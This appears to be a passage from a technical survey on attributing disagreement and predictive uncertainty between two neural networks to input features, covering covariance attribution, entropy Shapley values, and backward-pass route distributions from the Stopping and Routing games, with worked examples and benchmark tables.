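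*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) also divides the epistemic part among output classes, using a second-order expansion of the entropy. For two models, class k gets about (pₖ − qₖ)²/(8mₖ), where mₖ is the average of pₖ and qₖ. "Cat" gets 0.015 and "dog" 0.045, for a total of 0.060. (The paper's variance estimate divides by one less than the number of members, which would double these figures for a pair.) This shows which classes the models disagree about, but not which pixels are responsible.

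Disagreement between models is easier to measure than to interpret as uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that when networks train once on one fixed dataset, their disagreement can simply reflect their random starting weights. In one case that the paper solves exactly, the ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², where α sets the scale of the starting weights and τ is the spread of the prior, so the error can be arbitrarily large in either direction. This matters less when comparing two particular networks, because D is the quantity of interest and not an estimate of something else. But attributing a large share of D to a feature still isn't good evidence that the training data lacked examples of it.

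### Attributing the variance to pairs of features

Multiplying out the squared gap shows why single-feature shares are awkward:

(2x₁ − x₂)² = 4x₁² − 4x₁x₂ + x₂².

At (1, 1) the terms are 4, −4 and 1. The 4 belongs to x₁ and the 1 to x₂, but the −4 belongs to both features together. For this reason, *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) attributes the variance of an ensemble to pairs of features.

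They start by writing the variance as a weighted sum of products of two members' outputs. Each output has an ordinary attribution map, and the method gives a pair of features (i, j) the score of i in one map times the score of j in the other. Adding up these products with the right weights gives the covariance of the maps across the M members of the ensemble:

Rᵢⱼ = (1/M) Σₘ (φᵢ(yₘ) − φ̄ᵢ)(φⱼ(yₘ) − φ̄ⱼ),

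where yₘ is the output of member m and φ̄ᵢ is the average score of feature i. The method needs only one attribution map per member, so its cost grows in proportion to the size of the ensemble.

For two models the formula becomes very simple. Each map lies half a difference map away from the average, so Rᵢⱼ = ¼ΔᵢΔⱼ, where Δ is the difference map. Multiplying by 4 gives the matrix for the squared gap. With Δ = (2, −1) it is

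| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4 | −2 |
| x₂ | −2 | 1 |

The four entries sum to D, which is 1 here. Bley and colleagues prove that the matrix sums to the variance whenever each member's map sums to its output. If each map instead sums to the change in output from a baseline, as with integrated gradients, the matrix sums to the variance of those changes. They also prove that if a feature scores zero in every map, its row and column contain only zeros.

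There are two natural ways to reduce the matrix to one score per feature. Keeping only the diagonal gives (4, 1), which is non-negative but sums to 5 instead of the matrix total of 1. Splitting each off-diagonal term equally between its two features, which is the same as summing each row, gives (2, −1). These scores equal the Shapley shares and sum exactly to 1, but one of them is negative.

The matrix also captures differences between the models that the gradient misses. Bley and colleagues show that for piecewise linear networks, with gradient times input as the attribution method, each entry of the matrix equals half the corresponding entry of the variance's Hessian, multiplied by the feature values xᵢ and xⱼ. At (1, 2), where the linear models agree, the matrix for the squared gap is [[4, −4], [−4, 4]]. Its entries sum to zero because the outputs are equal, but its diagonal is (4, 4).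 Because the diagonal measures how far apart the models' attribution maps are, it can show that two models reach the same output in different ways, but it doesn't divide the output divergence among the features.

With only two models, every entry in the matrix is a product of two scores from the difference map, so the matrix adds no information to the map. It also loses the map's overall sign, because swapping A and B reverses every sign in the map but leaves the matrix unchanged. The pairwise method is more informative with three or more models.

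### How the pairwise method performed

Bley and colleagues tested their method on seven regression datasets, using either an ensemble of ten networks or ten random versions of one network produced by leaving dropout switched on (Monte Carlo dropout). They removed features from highest-scoring to lowest and recorded how fast the variance fell. The evaluation metric is the area under the variance curve, so lower is better. Each average covers the 100 most uncertain test inputs per dataset. "Cov" marks the pairwise method, built on either LRP or gradient times input.

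| Attribution of the variance | Ten networks | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| CovLRP, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| CovLRP, row sums | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| LRP applied directly | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Cov gradient × input, diagonal | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Gradient × input applied directly | 0.338 | 0.432 |
| Cov gradient × input, row sums | 0.343 | 0.434 |
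| Plain gradient | 0.482 | 0.510 |

The plain gradient did worst, even though these were the inputs with the most disagreement, where the gradient is least likely to vanish. The diagonal of CovLRP did best on average, but on kin8nm, a dataset about a robot arm, sampled Shapley values beat it 0.357 to 0.375 in the test with ten networks.

Much of the advantage seems to come from dropping the interactions. For ReLU networks without constant terms, the row sums of the gradient-based matrix equal half of gradient times input applied to the variance, so both give the same feature ranking. Their average scores in the table are almost equal. Bley and colleagues suggest that interaction terms are reliable only near the original input, and that removing features moves the input away from it.

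For two models, the diagonal is the square of the difference map, so it ranks features by the absolute size of their difference-map scores. If the result holds for a pair, this ranking should locate the features behind a disagreement better than exact signed shares do. This is a plausible guess, since nobody in this line of work has tested ensembles of two.

A second experiment used a known cause of disagreement. Bley and colleagues trained five image networks to classify celebrity photographs as male or female, leaving out every photograph with eyeglasses. They then fine-tuned copies of the networks on the omitted photographs, and repeated the procedure with hats. In the original ensembles, the attribution fell mainly on the eyeglasses or the hat, and fine-tuning greatly reduced that attribution. Accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points in both cases. The test images were the 100 on which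 fine-tuning lowered the variance most, so the result shows what the method finds when the cause is strong, but provides little evidence about typical images.

Their last example depends on the interactions. Ten networks predicted German electricity prices during a storm in February 2020, and the matrix showed a strong interaction between high renewable production and low demand around midnight. Bley and colleagues suspected that the difference between demand and renewable production drove the uncertainty, and across the month the uncertainty was higher when that difference was low. To compare interactions, they normalized each off-diagonal term by the corresponding diagonal terms, which turns it into a correlation. With two models, every correlation is +1 or −1 (unless a score is zero), so this analysis can't distinguish strong interactions from weak ones.

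### Shapley values for entropy

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara et al., 2023) attributes entropy instead of variance. Let h(x) be the entropy of a model's prediction for input x. The value of a subset S is the average of h when the features in S keep their actual values and the others come from reference data. The features' shares then sum to h(x) minus the average of h over the reference data. A feature with a positive share makes the prediction more uncertain than usual.

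Watson and colleagues let h be the total, aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. For an ensemble of two networks, the epistemic uncertainty is the JS divergence between their outputs, so the method can compute Shapley values for the divergence unchanged. These values sum to the divergence at x minus the average divergence. If the two networks have a JS divergence of 0.063 on the photograph and an average of 0.1 on the reference images, the values sum to −0.037. The attribution then explains why the networks disagree less than usual, which may not be what the user wanted to know.

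Subtracting one model's entropy map from the other's would be a mistake because it can miss their disagreement. If A gives the classes probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and B gives (0.1, 0.9), their entropies are equal, but their JS divergence is 0.368. The disagreement shows up only in the entropy of the average distribution. Watson and colleagues also discuss a Shapley game based on the KL divergence, but it compares a single model's full prediction with its prediction from only some of the features.

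Watson and colleagues' experiments support the general approach more than its use on pairs of networks. The experiment closest to that use created an ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout from networks that distinguished similar handwritten digits. The upper loop of a 9 reduced the epistemic uncertainty, while the odd angle and small bottom loop of an 8 raised it. They judged these maps by eye. In another experiment, they added noise to one feature in the test data of four medical and signal-processing datasets, and that feature received large scores, some positive and some negative. They also simulated data in which five features determined the average outcome and five others determined its variability. The features that affected only the average received scores close to zero when the variability was attributed. The noise and simulation tests both concern uncertainty in general, which can be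 high even when two models are identical.

The amount of computation is also a limitation. With 40 features, each Shapley value involves more than 500 billion subsets. Watson and colleagues note that sampling just over 0.1% of them covers half of the total weight, but reaching 90% takes more than half of the subsets. Comparing two models requires running both networks for each subset evaluated.

### Outputs with several parts

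Some models produce several outputs, such as the tokens in a sequence or the predicted prices for each hour of the next day. Comparing two such models one output at a time can miss a disagreement altogether. Suppose there are two outputs, each either 0 or 1. Model A gives probability ½ to both being 0 and ½ to both being 1, while model B gives each of the four combinations ¼. For either output alone, both models give 0 and 1 equal probability, so the divergence is zero. For the joint distributions, the KL divergence KL(A‖B) is ln 2, or about 0.693.

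*A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin et al., 2026) addresses this problem for the entropy of a single model. It defines Shapley values for three kinds of entropy: that of each output alone, that of each output given the earlier ones, and that of the whole sequence. A feature's Shapley value for the whole sequence is the sum of its values for each output given the earlier ones. In a simulation with four outputs, one feature controlled only the correlation between them. Its Shapley value was exactly zero for each output alone, but it was the largest negative contributor when the analysis took earlier outputs into account.

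The additive rule also holds for two models, because the KL divergence between two joint distributions is a sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the earlier outputs that model A would produce. Shapley values are linear, so a feature's shares for the steps add up to its share for the sequence. In the example above, the first step contributes 0 and the second contributes ln 2. A comparison of two language models should therefore condition each token on the tokens before it.

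Koenen and colleagues also compared two forecasting models, DeepAR and Chronos, on 100 electricity forecasts. The models had nearly the same average error (0.127 and 0.13), but dependence between time steps made up a much larger share of the attributions for Chronos. This resembles a case where two models agree for different reasons, though the study measured each model's uncertainty separately, not the divergence between them. The size of the difference in shares is also uncertain because two ways of estimating the entropy gave substantially different results for Chronos.

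### Finding a baseline without disagreement

*Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) applies integrated gradients to the entropy of a classifier's prediction. The baseline is a realistic image, rather than a black one, that resembles the input, gets the same label and has almost no entropy, so the scores sum to nearly all of the entropy at the input. To keep the search for this baseline realistic, the method uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. The full method also replaces the straight line between the two images with a path through these codes, so that the images along the way look realistic too.

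The maps were tested by blurring the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how much of the entropy disappeared. The reported results are for blurring that affects 5% of an image's information for handwritten digits and 10% for a smile classifier.

| Method | Digits | Smiles |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, plain baseline | 0.508 | 0.085 |
| Integrated gradients, searched baseline | 0.872 | 0.215 |
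| Searched baseline and realistic path | 0.866 | 0.389 |
| LIME | 0.021 | 0.015 |

The better baseline accounts for the entire improvement on digits, while on faces the path also matters. The maps are still signed, and some pixels lower the entropy.

The same search should work for two models. If both networks are almost certain of the same class on the baseline image, their output distributions are almost identical, so D is close to zero there and the shares sum to nearly D(x). But if the models predict different classes for the input, such as "cat" for A and "dog" for B, the baseline could be a clear cat or a clear dog, and the two choices will generally give different maps. Perez and colleagues did not face this choice because they explained one classifier at a time. Reporting both maps would be better than picking one without saying so.

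### Checking the attributions

In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) examined how to evaluate attributions of uncertainty. They used the diagonal version of the pairwise method with several attribution methods, on wine-quality data with 11 features and on handwritten digits. They built the ensembles with dropout and with dropconnect, which switches off random connections instead of neurons. Their eight metrics covered five properties, including whether an attribution map stays the same when recomputed and whether removing its top features lowers the uncertainty.

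Their clearest result is that the two methods that rely on random sampling, sampled Shapley values and LIME, ranked features inconsistently. When they recomputed the wine maps with different random seeds, the rankings had correlations of about 0.01 for sampled Shapley values and about 0.12 for LIME, compared with at least 0.96 for LRP, integrated gradients and gradient times input. When they pushed one feature at a time far outside its normal range, its rank in the map rose with the three deterministic methods and fell with the two sampling methods.

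This finding carries over to two models. Suppose a feature's true score is the same for both models, and sampling adds an independent error with variance σ² to each estimate. The expected square of the difference is then 2σ² instead of zero. These errors can't cancel on the diagonal, so two identical models would appear to disagree about every feature. Exact Shapley values don't have this problem, and reusing the same random samples for both models should reduce it.

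The evidence on removing features is less reassuring. On the wine data with dropconnect, the area under the curve was between 0.891 and 0.898 for the deterministic methods and between 0.941 and 0.947 for the sampling ones, a small difference given how unstable the sampled maps were. The attribution methods agreed closely on which wine samples scored high on this test (correlation 0.82), but hardly at all on which digits did (0.04). Schiller and colleagues point out that replacing a feature can move the input outside the training data and create new uncertainty.

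The test for features pushed out of range was also hard to interpret on images. Inverting patches of the digits lowered the ranking of the altered pixels under every method, and it isn't clear whether the flaw was in the maps or the test. Even the two metrics meant to measure whether added uncertainty is attributed to the right features were almost uncorrelated.

A removal test for two models would check whether D, rather than the ensemble's variance, falls as the features the map ranks highest are removed. It has the same weakness as the ensemble test, because two networks may diverge on an altered input for reasons unrelated to their original disagreement. Removing the same number of features at random provides a control. If D changes as much under random removal, the test provides little evidence about the map's accuracy. Replacing features with values that are plausible given the remaining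 ones, as Bley and colleagues did, also keeps the altered inputs closer to the networks' training data.

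## Reading the backward pass as a distribution over routes

To measure how differently two networks reach the same output, we need directly comparable descriptions of their calculations. *Playing the Network Backward* describes each calculation as a probability distribution. Gradients and LRP both use a backward pass that carries a score from the output back to the features. The paper recasts this pass as a random walk that starts at an output neuron and moves back one layer at a time until it reaches an input feature or ends early in a stop state. Each possible walk is a route, and the probabilities of all the routes on a given input form the network's route distribution.

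Some notation helps. Neuron j receives the activations aᵢ of the previous layer through weights Wᵢⱼ, and it has a constant bias bⱼ. It computes

zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢWᵢⱼ + bⱼ and, in a ReLU network, passes on aⱼ = max(zⱼ, 0).

A neuron is active if zⱼ is positive. The product aᵢWᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j.

### Excitation Backprop

The idea of walking backward at random is about ten years old. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, wanted to locate the part of a photograph that leads a classifier to recognise a particular object. Their walk starts at the output neuron for that object and repeatedly picks one of the neurons that feed the current one. From neuron j, it moves to neuron i with probability

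aᵢWᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖWₖⱼ,

where the sum covers only positive weights. The walk never follows a negative weight.

The example neuron in *Playing the Network Backward* has incoming weights 7, 2 and −1. If its three predecessors have activations 1, 2 and 3, their contributions are 7, 4 and −3. Excitation Backprop moves to the first predecessor with probability 7/11, to the second with probability 4/11, and never to the third.

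Zhang and colleagues point out that this walk is an absorbing Markov chain. The next step depends only on the current neuron, and every walk eventually reaches a state it cannot leave, here a neuron in the lowest layer of the walk. The probabilities can therefore be calculated without listing every route, even though a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each has a billion possible sequences of hidden neurons. The probability of visiting neuron i is the sum, over all neurons j in the layer above, of the probability of visiting j times the probability of stepping from j to i. One backward pass through the layers gives all of these probabilities, and its last step gives the arrival probabilities.

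In practice the walk stops at a convolutional layer, because subtracting the dataset's average can make pixel values negative, and the formula doesn't work with negative values. The resulting maps can help show what a network has learned. For the tag "father", one classifier's map was mostly on the child in the photograph.

Because the method ignores negative weights, its map for "elephant" in a photograph with an elephant and a zebra also highlighted the zebra. To correct this, the method adds an artificial "non-elephant" output neuron, whose incoming weights are those of the elephant neuron with the signs reversed, and subtracts its map from the original. The subtraction cancels neurons that both walks are likely to reach. The probabilities in each map sum to 1, so the difference sums to zero, and the method keeps only its positive part. This compares two walks through one network by their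 arrival probabilities, without considering the routes they took.

### A ReLU network as a game

Another way to handle negative weights comes from game theory. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos (2025), in *ReLU and Softplus Neural Nets as Zero-Sum Turn-Based Games*, proved that the output of a ReLU network equals the value of a game that two players play backward through it. Max tries to make the final payoff large and Min tries to make it small. Each neuron has two states, one in which Max has the turn and one in which Min does. The player with the turn can stop, which ends the game with no further payoff, or continue to a random neuron in the previous layer. The chance of moving to neuron i is |Wᵢⱼ| divided by

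γⱼ = Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|,

the sum of the absolute incoming weights. A positive weight leaves the turn with the same player, and a negative weight passes it to the opponent. Continuing pays Max the neuron's bias, or minus the bias in Min's state. At the end, Max receives the value of the input feature, again with the sign reversed if Min has the turn. Everything that happens after a move counts γⱼ times, which restores the magnitude that dividing by γⱼ removed.

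Their worked example has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(7x₁ − 8x₂ + 42, 0)
h₂ = max(−x₁ − 2x₂ + 33, 0)
y = max(2h₁ − 5h₂ + 7, 0).

At the input (10, 10), the hidden activations are 32 and 3, and the output is 64 − 15 + 7 = 56. The game starts at the output with Max's turn. It moves to h₁ with probability 2/7, leaving Max in charge, or to h₂ with probability 5/7, passing the turn to Min. The position at h₁ is worth 32 to Max and the position at h₂ is worth −3, so the starting position is worth

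7 · (2/7 · 32 + 5/7 · (−3)) + 7 = 56.

Computing the value of the game is therefore the same calculation as running the network forward. The forward pass also gives the players' best choices, since both do best to continue at active neurons and stop at inactive ones.

Gaubert and Vlassopoulos use the game to bound a network's output when its inputs lie in known ranges, and to certify that an input has a given property. They were not trying to explain individual predictions, but their construction already assigns a probability to every backward route, including routes through negative weights.

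### The Stopping Game

*Playing the Network Backward* adapts this construction into the Stopping Game, which has two players, + and −. When both play their best strategies, a route develops as follows.

1. Start at the output neuron being explained, with the turn belonging to +.
2. At an inactive neuron, go to the stop state.
3. At an active neuron j, move to predecessor i with probability |Wᵢⱼ|/γⱼ.
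4. Change the player if Wᵢⱼ is negative, and keep the same player if it is positive.
5. On reaching an input feature, end the route and record which player has the turn.

A route ends with + if it has crossed an even number of negative weights and with − if it has crossed an odd number.

For the neuron with weights 7, 2 and −1, γ is 10, so the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The third step also passes the turn to player −. In the paper's example, the third predecessor is inactive, with z = −60. This is the net result for player − of continuing from there, which would give 40 to player − and 100 to player +, so player − stops. One tenth of the routes through the example neuron therefore end in the stop state one layer further back.

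Gaubert and Vlassopoulos's earlier game has a single value, −60 in this example, whereas the Stopping Game gives each player a separate non-negative payoff. The weights split in the same way, into W = W⁺ − W⁻, where both parts are non-negative. Each neuron then carries two non-negative streams whose difference is its ordinary activation.

A related split appeared a few months earlier. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, used the identity

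ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

to write a whole ReLU network as the difference of two networks with only non-negative weights. For the inactive neuron above, a is 40 and b is 100, so their two streams carry 100 and 100. Both streams in the Stopping Game carry 0. The version in *Hidden Monotonicity* preserves information from inactive neurons and makes each stream a convex function, but without subtraction the values explode in deep networks, and much of the paper is about keeping them under control. The Stopping Game gives up convexity. In exchange, a closed neuron really does end a route, as it does in the gradient.

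### Getting the gradient back

The gradient of a ReLU network with respect to feature i is a sum over routes from the output to that feature. By the chain rule, each route contributes the product of the weights along it if every neuron on the route is active. We can recover the same contributions from the Stopping Game, where a route's probability is the product of the fractions |Wᵢⱼ|/γⱼ. Multiplying this probability by the γ of every neuron from which the route continued gives the product of the absolute weights, and the final player determines the sign.

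For each feature, let Γ₊ be the sum of these reweighted probabilities over the routes that end there with +, and let Γ₋ be the corresponding sum for −. Then

∂f/∂xᵢ = Γ₊(i) − Γ₋(i).

*Playing the Network Backward* proves this for every layer of a ReLU network. Γ₊ and Γ₋ are both nonnegative, and all the cancellation happens in the final subtraction.

The network with two hidden neurons has four routes at the input (10, 10), where every neuron is active.

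| Route from the output | Probability | Product of γ | Reweighted | Final player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, then x₁ | 0.133 | 7 × 15 | 14 | + |
| h₁, then x₂ | 0.152 | 7 × 15 | 16 | − |
| h₂, then x₁ | 0.238 | 7 × 3 | 5 | + |
| h₂, then x₂ | 0.476 | 7 × 3 | 10 | + |

For x₁, Γ₊ is 14 + 5 and Γ₋ is 0, so the gradient is 19. For x₂, Γ₊ is 10 and Γ₋ is 16, so the gradient is −6. Differentiating the formula for y gives the same numbers.

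If x₂ rises from 10 to 12, h₂ becomes inactive. The 5/7 of the routes that pass through h₂ then end in the stop state, leaving only the two routes through h₁. The gradient becomes (14, −16).

In ReLU networks, the choice between stopping and continuing is deterministic. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos show that if the players are rewarded for randomising this choice, the game describes Softplus networks, which replace ReLU's sharp corner with a smooth curve. A neuron then continues with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z/θ)), where θ sets the amount of smoothing. *Playing the Network Backward* recovers the gradient of these networks in the same way.

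### What the route probabilities leave out

The route distribution uses only the probability column of the table. At (10, 10), the arrival probabilities are 0.371 for x₁ and 0.629 for x₂, although the gradient is more than three times as large for x₁. One reason is that the routes to x₂ partly cancel in the gradient, whereas their probabilities add. The other is that h₂ has small incoming weights, which reduce its inputs' influence on the output but don't affect the probability of reaching h₂.

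Many backward routes reach a feature with a high arrival probability, but that feature may not strongly affect the output. *Playing the Network Backward* compares two networks by the distance between their route distributions, so the comparison depends on where the routes go and not on the magnitudes that turn them into a gradient.

Leaving out the magnitudes also causes a problem when we compare networks. Suppose we multiply the incoming weights and the bias of h₁ by 5 and divide its outgoing weight by 5. The new network computes the same function, with the same gradient. But the outgoing weight is now 0.4 instead of 2, so the probability of moving from the output to h₁ falls from 2/7, or 0.286, to 0.4/5.4, or 0.074. Two networks can therefore have different route distributions in the Stopping Game only because their hidden neurons are scaled differently. Whether this matters in practice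 depends on how the networks were trained. A lightly fine-tuned copy probably keeps most of the original's scaling, but there is no reason to expect two networks trained from different random starts to share it.

### LRP and the αβ rule

Unlike the gradient, LRP divides up the output itself, starting with a relevance of f(x) at the output neuron. Under the basic rule, neuron j passes the fraction aᵢWᵢⱼ/zⱼ of its relevance to each predecessor i. With contributions of 7, 4 and −3, zⱼ is 8 and the fractions are 0.875, 0.5 and −0.375.

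Scores can become very large when contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions were 7, 2 and −8.9, z would be 0.1, and one unit of relevance would become scores of 70, 20 and −89. These still sum to 1, but they can obscure everything else in the map.

The αβ rule avoids this by normalising the positive and the negative contributions separately. Write [u]⁺ = max(u, 0) and [u]⁻ = max(−u, 0). Let Sⱼ⁺ be the sum of neuron j's positive contributions, including its bias if that is positive, and let Sⱼ⁻ be the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. Then

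Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( α [aᵢWᵢⱼ]⁺ / (Sⱼ⁺ + ε) − β [aᵢWᵢⱼ]⁻ / (Sⱼ⁻ + ε) ) Rⱼ,

with α − β = 1. The small constant ε keeps the denominators away from zero. Adding it to each denominator separately is the convention of common LRP software, and the original description of LRP does not combine the two rules in this way.

With α = 2, β = 1 and ε = 0, the contributions 7, 4 and −3 receive fractions of 14/11, 8/11 and −1, which sum to 1. The rule preserves the total only if the neuron has contributions of both signs. If all are positive, the fractions sum to α, so the neuron passes on twice the relevance it received. Relevance assigned to a bias disappears from the map, which is another reason the final scores may not sum to the output.

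With α = 1 and β = 0, the negative part vanishes and the rule coincides with Excitation Backprop. Researchers had already derived this special case from the theory of deep Taylor decomposition, but they left open how to account mathematically for the general αβ rule. *Playing the Network Backward* offers the Routing Game as a solution.

### The Routing Game

The Stopping Game can't reproduce LRP, because its moves depend only on the weights, while LRP divides relevance according to activation times weight. In the Routing Game, each neuron has separate positive and negative branches. A route stops at an inactive neuron, as before. At an active neuron, it takes one of the two branches, each with probability ½, and the negative branch passes the turn to the other player. The player then chooses a predecessor. On the positive branch, the probability of choosing neuron i is

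[aᵢWᵢⱼ]⁺ / (Sⱼ⁺ + ε),

and on the negative branch it is the same expression with minus signs in place of the plus signs. The remaining probability goes to the bias and to ε, and routes that choose either one end there.

These probabilities are the players' best strategies in a game with an unusual payoff. A player who picks probabilities πᵢ receives the average of the logarithms of the contributions, plus a bonus for spreading the choice:

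Σᵢ πᵢ ln(aᵢWᵢⱼ) + τ · H(π).

H is the entropy and τ is the temperature. The maximum occurs when πᵢ is proportional to (aᵢWᵢⱼ)^(1/τ). At τ = 1, πᵢ is proportional to the contribution aᵢWᵢⱼ itself, as in LRP. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the larger contributions. With contributions of 7 and 4 on the positive branch, the larger one has probability 0.64 at τ = 1 and 0.75 at τ = 0.5.

To recover the αβ rule, we give each route a weight of 2α for every positive branch it takes and 2β for every negative branch. The factors of 2 cancel the probabilities of ½, so each step contributes exactly one of the terms in the rule. Changing players on the negative branch supplies the minus sign. The theorem states that at τ = 1, for any ε ≥ 0,

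Rᵢ = f(x) · (Γ₊(i) − Γ₋(i)),

where Γ₊ and Γ₋ are again the total weighted probabilities of the routes that arrive at i with each player. It holds exactly for ReLU networks.

The table compares the methods on the example neuron, with activations of 1, 2 and 3 and no bias or ε. After the contributions, the next three rows show probabilities, and the last two show the fractions of relevance that LRP passes on.

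| | Weight 7 | Weight 2 | Weight −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 7 | 4 | −3 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.636 | 0.364 | 0 |
| Stopping Game | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Routing Game | 0.318 | 0.182 | 0.500 |
| Basic LRP | 0.875 | 0.500 | −0.375 |
| αβ rule with α = 2, β = 1 | 1.273 | 0.727 | −1.000 |

Half of the routes in the Routing Game follow the weight of −1, the smallest of the three, because it is the only option on the negative branch. They would still follow it if it were −0.001. If the third predecessor were inactive, the negative branch would have no options and half of the routes would end there. The even split is harmless for the αβ map because α and β are applied afterwards as weights. But the route distribution includes the split without the weights, so switching from α = 2, β = 1 to α = 1, β = 0 changes the map but not the route probabilities.

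The Routing Game avoids the scaling problem. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 5 makes its activation five times larger, and dividing its outgoing weights by 5 then returns its contributions to their original values, so with ε = 0 the route probabilities stay the same. Other ways of rewiring a network without changing its function, such as moving a constant from one layer to the next, can still alter them.

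Route distributions can reveal disagreement between two models even when their outputs are identical. The linear pair from the earlier sections, f_A = 3x₁ + x₂ and f_B = x₁ + 2x₂, is an example. At the input (1, 2), both models output 5, but A's contributions are 3 and 2, while B's are 1 and 4. Among the routes that reach the input in the Routing Game, 60% of A's and 20% of B's go to x₁. In the Stopping Game, where the moves don't depend on the feature values, the shares are 75% and 33%.

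### Skip connections and max-pooling

Many networks contain skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that information can bypass the layer. A backward route that reaches such a sum, z = x + y, must continue through either x or y. Both games assign each term probability ½.

The network does not determine this split. *Playing the Network Backward* describes it as a convention and justifies it as the choice that assumes the least about which term matters more. In the Stopping Game, changing the split changes the route distribution, but the gradient remains correct because routes through less likely terms receive larger weights. In the Routing Game, the split also affects the attribution, so this split gives a term that supplies 9 of a total of 10 the same relevance as the term that supplies 1.

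This arbitrariness compounds with depth, because a route through a network with many skip connections is split repeatedly. Two networks of the same design share the same arbitrary split at each of these connections, so their route distributions may look more alike, or less alike, than they would if the split followed the size of the terms.

Max-pooling keeps only the largest of several activations, so the route moves to that activation with probability 1. If activations tie for largest, the route moves to the one with the lowest index.

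### Attention and LayerNorm

Vision transformers such as ViT-B/16 cut an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and treat each patch as a token. Their attention layers mix information between tokens. Every token produces a query, a key and a value, and the match between the query of token t and the key of token k determines an attention weight Aₜₖ. The output for token t is a weighted average of all the values, with weights Aₜₖ that sum to 1 over k. LayerNorm rescales each token using the mean and spread of its own features.

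Both operations depend on the input in a way that a fixed set of weights cannot express, which breaks the bookkeeping of LRP. *Playing the Network Backward* handles them as some earlier methods did, by running the network forward once and then holding the attention weights and the LayerNorm statistics fixed. What remains of the attention layer is linear. A route that arrives at the output of token t moves back to feature e of token k with a probability proportional to

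Aₜₖ [Xₖₑ Wₑ]^±,

where Xₖₑ is the feature's value, Wₑ is the weight that carries it into the value vector, and the sign matches the branch the route has taken. For example, suppose a token pays 80% of its attention to a patch whose contribution is 1 and 20% to a patch whose contribution is 6. The products are 0.8 and 1.2, so the route goes to the second patch with probability 0.6, despite the lower attention weight.

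No route passes through the queries or the keys, so the map shows how information flowed given the attention pattern, but not why the network attended to those patches. When two transformers are compared, a difference in attention changes the routes, but the map won't trace it to the patches that caused it. If a caption in one corner makes one network attend to a dog's face and the other to its paws, the routes will differ at the face and the paws, but the map won't show that the caption caused this. By contrast, AttnLRP, an earlier version of LRP for transformers, also sends relevance through the queries and keys.

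ViT-B/16 needs one more approximation because its neurons use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies z by a factor between 0 and 1. The method holds this factor fixed as well. Some routes then enter the stop state at every GELU neuron, instead of only at inactive ones. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the code treats the final averaging layer and batch normalisation slightly differently from the exact αβ rule. The theorems therefore apply to a simplified version of ViT-B/16 and only approximately to the ResNet-50 code.

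### How the single-model maps score

The games also produce ordinary attribution maps, and *Playing the Network Backward* tests them on 565 ImageNet photographs from 50 classes. Localization measures how much of a map's score falls inside a human-drawn outline of the object. Pixel-flipping removes the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks the network's score for the class, so lower numbers mean the map found pixels the network relied on. The study chose settings for every tunable method on 50 separate validation images.

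| Method on ViT-B/16 | Localization (higher is better) | Pixel-flipping, first 20% of pixels (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Routing Game, tuned for localization | 0.711 | 7.48 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| Routing Game, exact αβ rule | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 |

The tuned Routing Game clearly has the best localization, but it scores worse than both LRP variants on pixel-flipping. Choosing its settings for faithfulness instead lowers the pixel-flipping score to 6.78, which is still worse than AttnLRP's. The two measures can disagree because a classifier may well use the background, such as the grass behind a cow, and a map that correctly highlights that grass scores lower on localization.

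The gain in localization comes from departures from the exact αβ rule, which scores only 0.509, rather than from the theorem. The main departures are a temperature of 0.4 and an adjustment that shifts attention away from noise-sensitive tokens. These changes also made the maps less stable, raising the largest change in a map under small input perturbations from 0.166 to 0.729.

The tuned settings carried over to a second dataset, Pascal VOC, where the Routing Game scored 0.459 without retuning. The best competing method scored 0.413, even though all the competitors were retuned on the new images. On convolutional networks, the Routing Game's lead in localization was large for VGG-16 (0.685 against 0.613) and small for ResNet-50 (0.719 against 0.711). LRP variants again scored best on pixel-flipping.

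## Splitting the Hellinger distance between routes into a map over inputs

Localization and pixel-flipping scores evaluate one network's map at a time. *Playing the Network Backward* compares two networks' route distributions directly. It divides the squared Hellinger distance between them among the places where routes end, and the shares are never negative and add up exactly to the full squared distance.

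### Grouping routes by endpoint

Write Π_A(r) and Π_B(r) for the probabilities that networks A and B give to route r. The squared Hellinger distance between the two route distributions is

H² = ½ Σᵣ (√Π_A(r) − √Π_B(r))².

Each route contributes one term to H² and ends in exactly one place, either an input feature or the stop state. We can therefore add up the terms separately for each endpoint. The subtotals sum to H², and none is negative because every term is a square. A feature's subtotal is its share of the disagreement.

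The same formula, applied to output distributions, has one term per class. The term for "cat" doesn't belong to any one pixel, because the probability of "cat" depends on all the pixels together. Methods that attribute an output divergence to pixels therefore need something else, such as a gradient or a baseline.

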